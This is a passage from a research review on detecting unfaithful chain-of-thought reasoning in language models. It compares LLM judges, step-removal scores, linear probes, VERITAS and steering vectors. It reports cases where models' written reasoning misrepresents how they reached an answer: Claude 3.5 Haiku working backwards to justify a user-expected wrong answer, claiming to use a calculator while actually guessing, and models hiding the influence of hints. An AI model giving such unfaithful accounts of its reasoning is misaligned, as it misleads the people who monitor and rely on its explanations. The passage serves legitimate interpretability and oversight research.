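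The next table gives the AUROCs. Angdembay and colleagues computed the judge's AUROCs from 1,303 chains and the others from the 633 chains that had all the necessary data. The judge's results on the smaller set are similar.

| Signal | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | | |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

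Only the judge detected unfaithful reasoning better than simply checking whether the answer was wrong. It saw the question and the chain of thought but not the correct answer, and it was much better at spotting unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers than behind wrong ones. The algorithmic signals included how much the answer's probabilities jump from step to step and whether each step follows from the ones before it. On wrong answers, none of the algorithmic signals was detectably better than chance, though the samples are too small to rule out modest effects.

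### Why step removal points the wrong way

The step-removal score is the average change in the answer's probability when one step is missing. For a chain *c* with *T* steps and answer *a*,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \bigl|P(a \mid c) - P(a \mid c \text{ without step } i)\bigr|$$

The score had an AUROC of 0.349, so unfaithful chains usually scored higher than faithful ones, even though a high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. The average score was lowest for correct answers with faithful reasoning (0.230) and highest for correct answers with unfaithful reasoning (0.405).

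Angdembay and colleagues propose that if a model really solved a problem, it can solve it again with a step missing, as in the example of John's apples, so its answer stays the same. A model that produced a chain to justify an answer it couldn't have worked out would be unable to do this, so deleting a step would be more likely to change its answer.

The half about solved problems is convincing, and it fits the earlier finding that models often don't need their written steps on easy questions. The half about rationalisations is less convincing, because if the model had fixed its answer before writing the chain, deleting a step should make little difference. Lanham and colleagues' tests rely on that assumption.

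Angdembay and colleagues found the same inversion in chains where a hint had changed the model's answer from wrong to correct but the reasoning did not mention the hint. The AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. However, they compared these chains with chains for questions the model had solved without a hint, where low scores are likely anyway. They acknowledge that the result supports their account of the metric more than it provides independent evidence about faithfulness.

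### Can a reader's label be the truth about a computation?

The inversion could also mean the labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal reasoning is unobservable and that their annotators looked for visible signs instead. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such labels measure how the reasoning looks to people.

Some visible signs are still good evidence that a chain is unfaithful. If a chain argues for A throughout and then gives B as the answer, the written argument can't be the whole reason for B. A skipped step is weaker evidence, because the model may have left out an obvious step or done two steps at once. A chain with no warning signs can also be unfaithful. For example, a model might write an accurate paragraph about Mississippian mounds even though it chose the correct option because of the professor.

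The annotators could plausibly see whether an answer was correct, and a reader who knows an answer is wrong will look harder for flaws in the reasoning. The 69% may partly reflect this. Angdembay and colleagues reply that the difference between correct and wrong answers remains when they use the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness, but that label comes from the same annotation process. Their hint experiment answers the objection better, because its labels don't depend on anyone's reading.

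The LLM judge's lead is also less impressive if the labels describe only the text. The judge is given the same text as the annotators and can use the same signs, so its score of 0.782 shows how well it reproduces the judgments of careful human readers. The labels are useful for that purpose, but they can't establish how a model computed its answer.

### Looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared the account that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, gives of itself with its internal computation. The model's individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy that replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew a graph of which features activate which others on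 a given prompt.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and it answered Sacramento. This is a perturbation like the others in this field, but it changes an intermediate step instead of a word.

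When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. The other works like a lookup table and finds that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. In another prompt, where the model was about to write 1995, replacing the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as the graph implied.

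No annotator could have found this explanation unfaithful by reading it, because the arithmetic is right and no step is missing. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to add by a separate process.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a harder problem and an expected solution to check. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the chain of thought rationalised an incorrect solution, and the graph showed the model had worked backwards from it. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the user expects 4, a model can write 0.8 as the previous result without calculating it. When the model wasn't given an expected solution, its chain of thought described using a calculator, but the graph showed it had guessed.

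These examples prove that such mismatches happen, but they don't establish how often. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. The copy is also imperfect, and it takes the attention weights as given, so the graphs don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

### Linear probes

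A linear probe is a much cheaper way to use internal evidence. It is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations *h* at one layer and position and estimates the probability that a chain is unfaithful:

$$P(\text{unfaithful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled chains and then test the probe on new ones. The activations usually contain thousands of numbers, so with a few hundred chains a probe can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new data.

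Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on the FaithCoT-Bench labels. On wrong answers, where the algorithmic signals had failed, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.67. On correct answers, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.70. The results for Llama on correct answers and Qwen on wrong ones were not statistically significant. Probes trained on one type of answer, correct or wrong, didn't work on the other. The samples were small, with only 26 unfaithful chains for Llama's correct answers.

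The researchers also tried to get more training data by giving models the correct answer and telling them to justify it. Probes could tell the resulting chains of thought from genuine solutions in all seven models tested. But the Llama and Qwen probes failed to detect the chains that people had labelled unfaithful, so a probe that works on staged examples can still fail on natural ones.

### Why decodable information need not be used

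Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information related to the label. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, *u* and *v*, which are equal in every example. The score of option B is 3*u*. A probe that reads *v* predicts the score perfectly, but changing *v* has no effect on the answer.

Similarly, after the professor's sentence, the activations may record that the prompt mentions a professor, because that could help predict a later word. A probe can detect this whether or not his opinion affected the answer. The probe might also respond to something else that is correlated with unfaithful reasoning, such as the difficulty of the question.

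To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. Angdembay and colleagues tried this on a small scale with their Llama probe. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction flipped the outcome they measured in 22% of cases, compared with 8% for a random direction. They call this a sanity check because it covered only 51 cases, made large changes to the activations, and used a single random direction for comparison.

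### VERITAS

A probe usually reads one layer at one position. VERITAS, from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follows the activations through the layers and over the course of the chain. It translates them into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer *L* at the same position and later ones:

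$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average is over ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual last step gives the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write. VERITAS then works as follows:

1. Run a question and its chain through an open model, and average the activations at each layer over each fifth of the chain.
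2. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful chain, compute the average difference between their activations.
3. Use the lens to find words that match this difference, called anchors. They include words about the task, such as "prompt", and about checking, such as "verify".
4. Measure how well a new chain's activations match the anchors, where they match and how the match changes, and train a linear classifier on the results.

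The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains, so random guessing would score 0.5. These results come from running the chains through Qwen3-4B.

| FaithCoT-Bench questions | LLM judge | Better of two probes | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.571 | 0.726 | 0.768 |
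| HLE-Bio (biology) | 0.444 | 0.545 | 0.641 |

VERITAS scored highest on all four sets, including when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B. But they report its best-scoring combination of features, while the probes used a layer fixed in advance. The judge was also a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. VERITAS averages 0.723 in the table, only slightly above the score of about 0.70 from knowing whether the answer is wrong. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but without separate results for correct and wrong answers, it is unclear how much of VERITAS's performance comes from detecting errors.

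A more basic problem with calling this the model's computation is that Qwen3-4B didn't write any of these chains. Its activations show how it processes text written by Llama, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o mini or Gemini, so they can't show what happened inside the model that wrote the text. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B instead, it had written only some of the chains. VERITAS may be good at assessing reasoning, but when another model wrote the chain, it has the same limitation as an annotator because all its information about that model's reasoning comes from the text.

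### Steering a model towards acknowledging cues

Steering changes the activations during generation, so it can test whether a direction affects what the model writes. In July 2026, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used cues that included the Stanford professor. They took the average activations from chains that mentioned the cue and subtracted the average from chains that didn't. While the model wrote a new chain, they added the resulting vector *v* to its activations, scaled to a fixed strength α:

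$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Steering reliably increased acknowledgement only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. With the professor's cue, the rate rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA. Acknowledgement changed little overall in Gemma 3 4B or Qwen 3.5 9B.

The 6-point gain on GPQA is a net figure. Steering made 22% of the chains start mentioning the professor and 16% stop. Counting only the chains that improved would have made the method look nearly four times as effective.

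Where steering worked, it generalised well. A vector built from one cue or dataset worked about as well on another as a vector built for that one. Three other ways of building the vector gave similar results, including one based on a general intention to consider the hints in the problem, without naming a cue.

The researchers used probes to choose which layer to steer, but on GPQA a better probe didn't mean a larger effect. For Gemma 3 12B, the probe for a cue about the automatic grader had an AUROC of 0.66, and steering raised acknowledgement by 1 point. For a cue about an unethical tip, the figures were 0.64 and 18 points. The comparison covered few cues, and their AUROCs were similar, so it could have missed a weak relationship. The researchers also picked each layer by its test score, which makes the probes look better than they are.

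Mentioning a cue more often isn't necessarily more faithful. Nguyen and colleagues kept questions on which the cue hadn't changed the answer, so some of the new mentions may concern a cue that made no difference. They did check whether steering made the model follow the cue more often. On MMLU, Gemma 3 12B chose the cued option 32% of the time before steering and 35% after, while the share of those choices without an acknowledgement fell from 31% to 5%. That share would also fall if the model had started to mention the professor in nearly every chain. Hase and Potts's measure would penalize a model that always said he influenced its answer, because it also counts false alarms.
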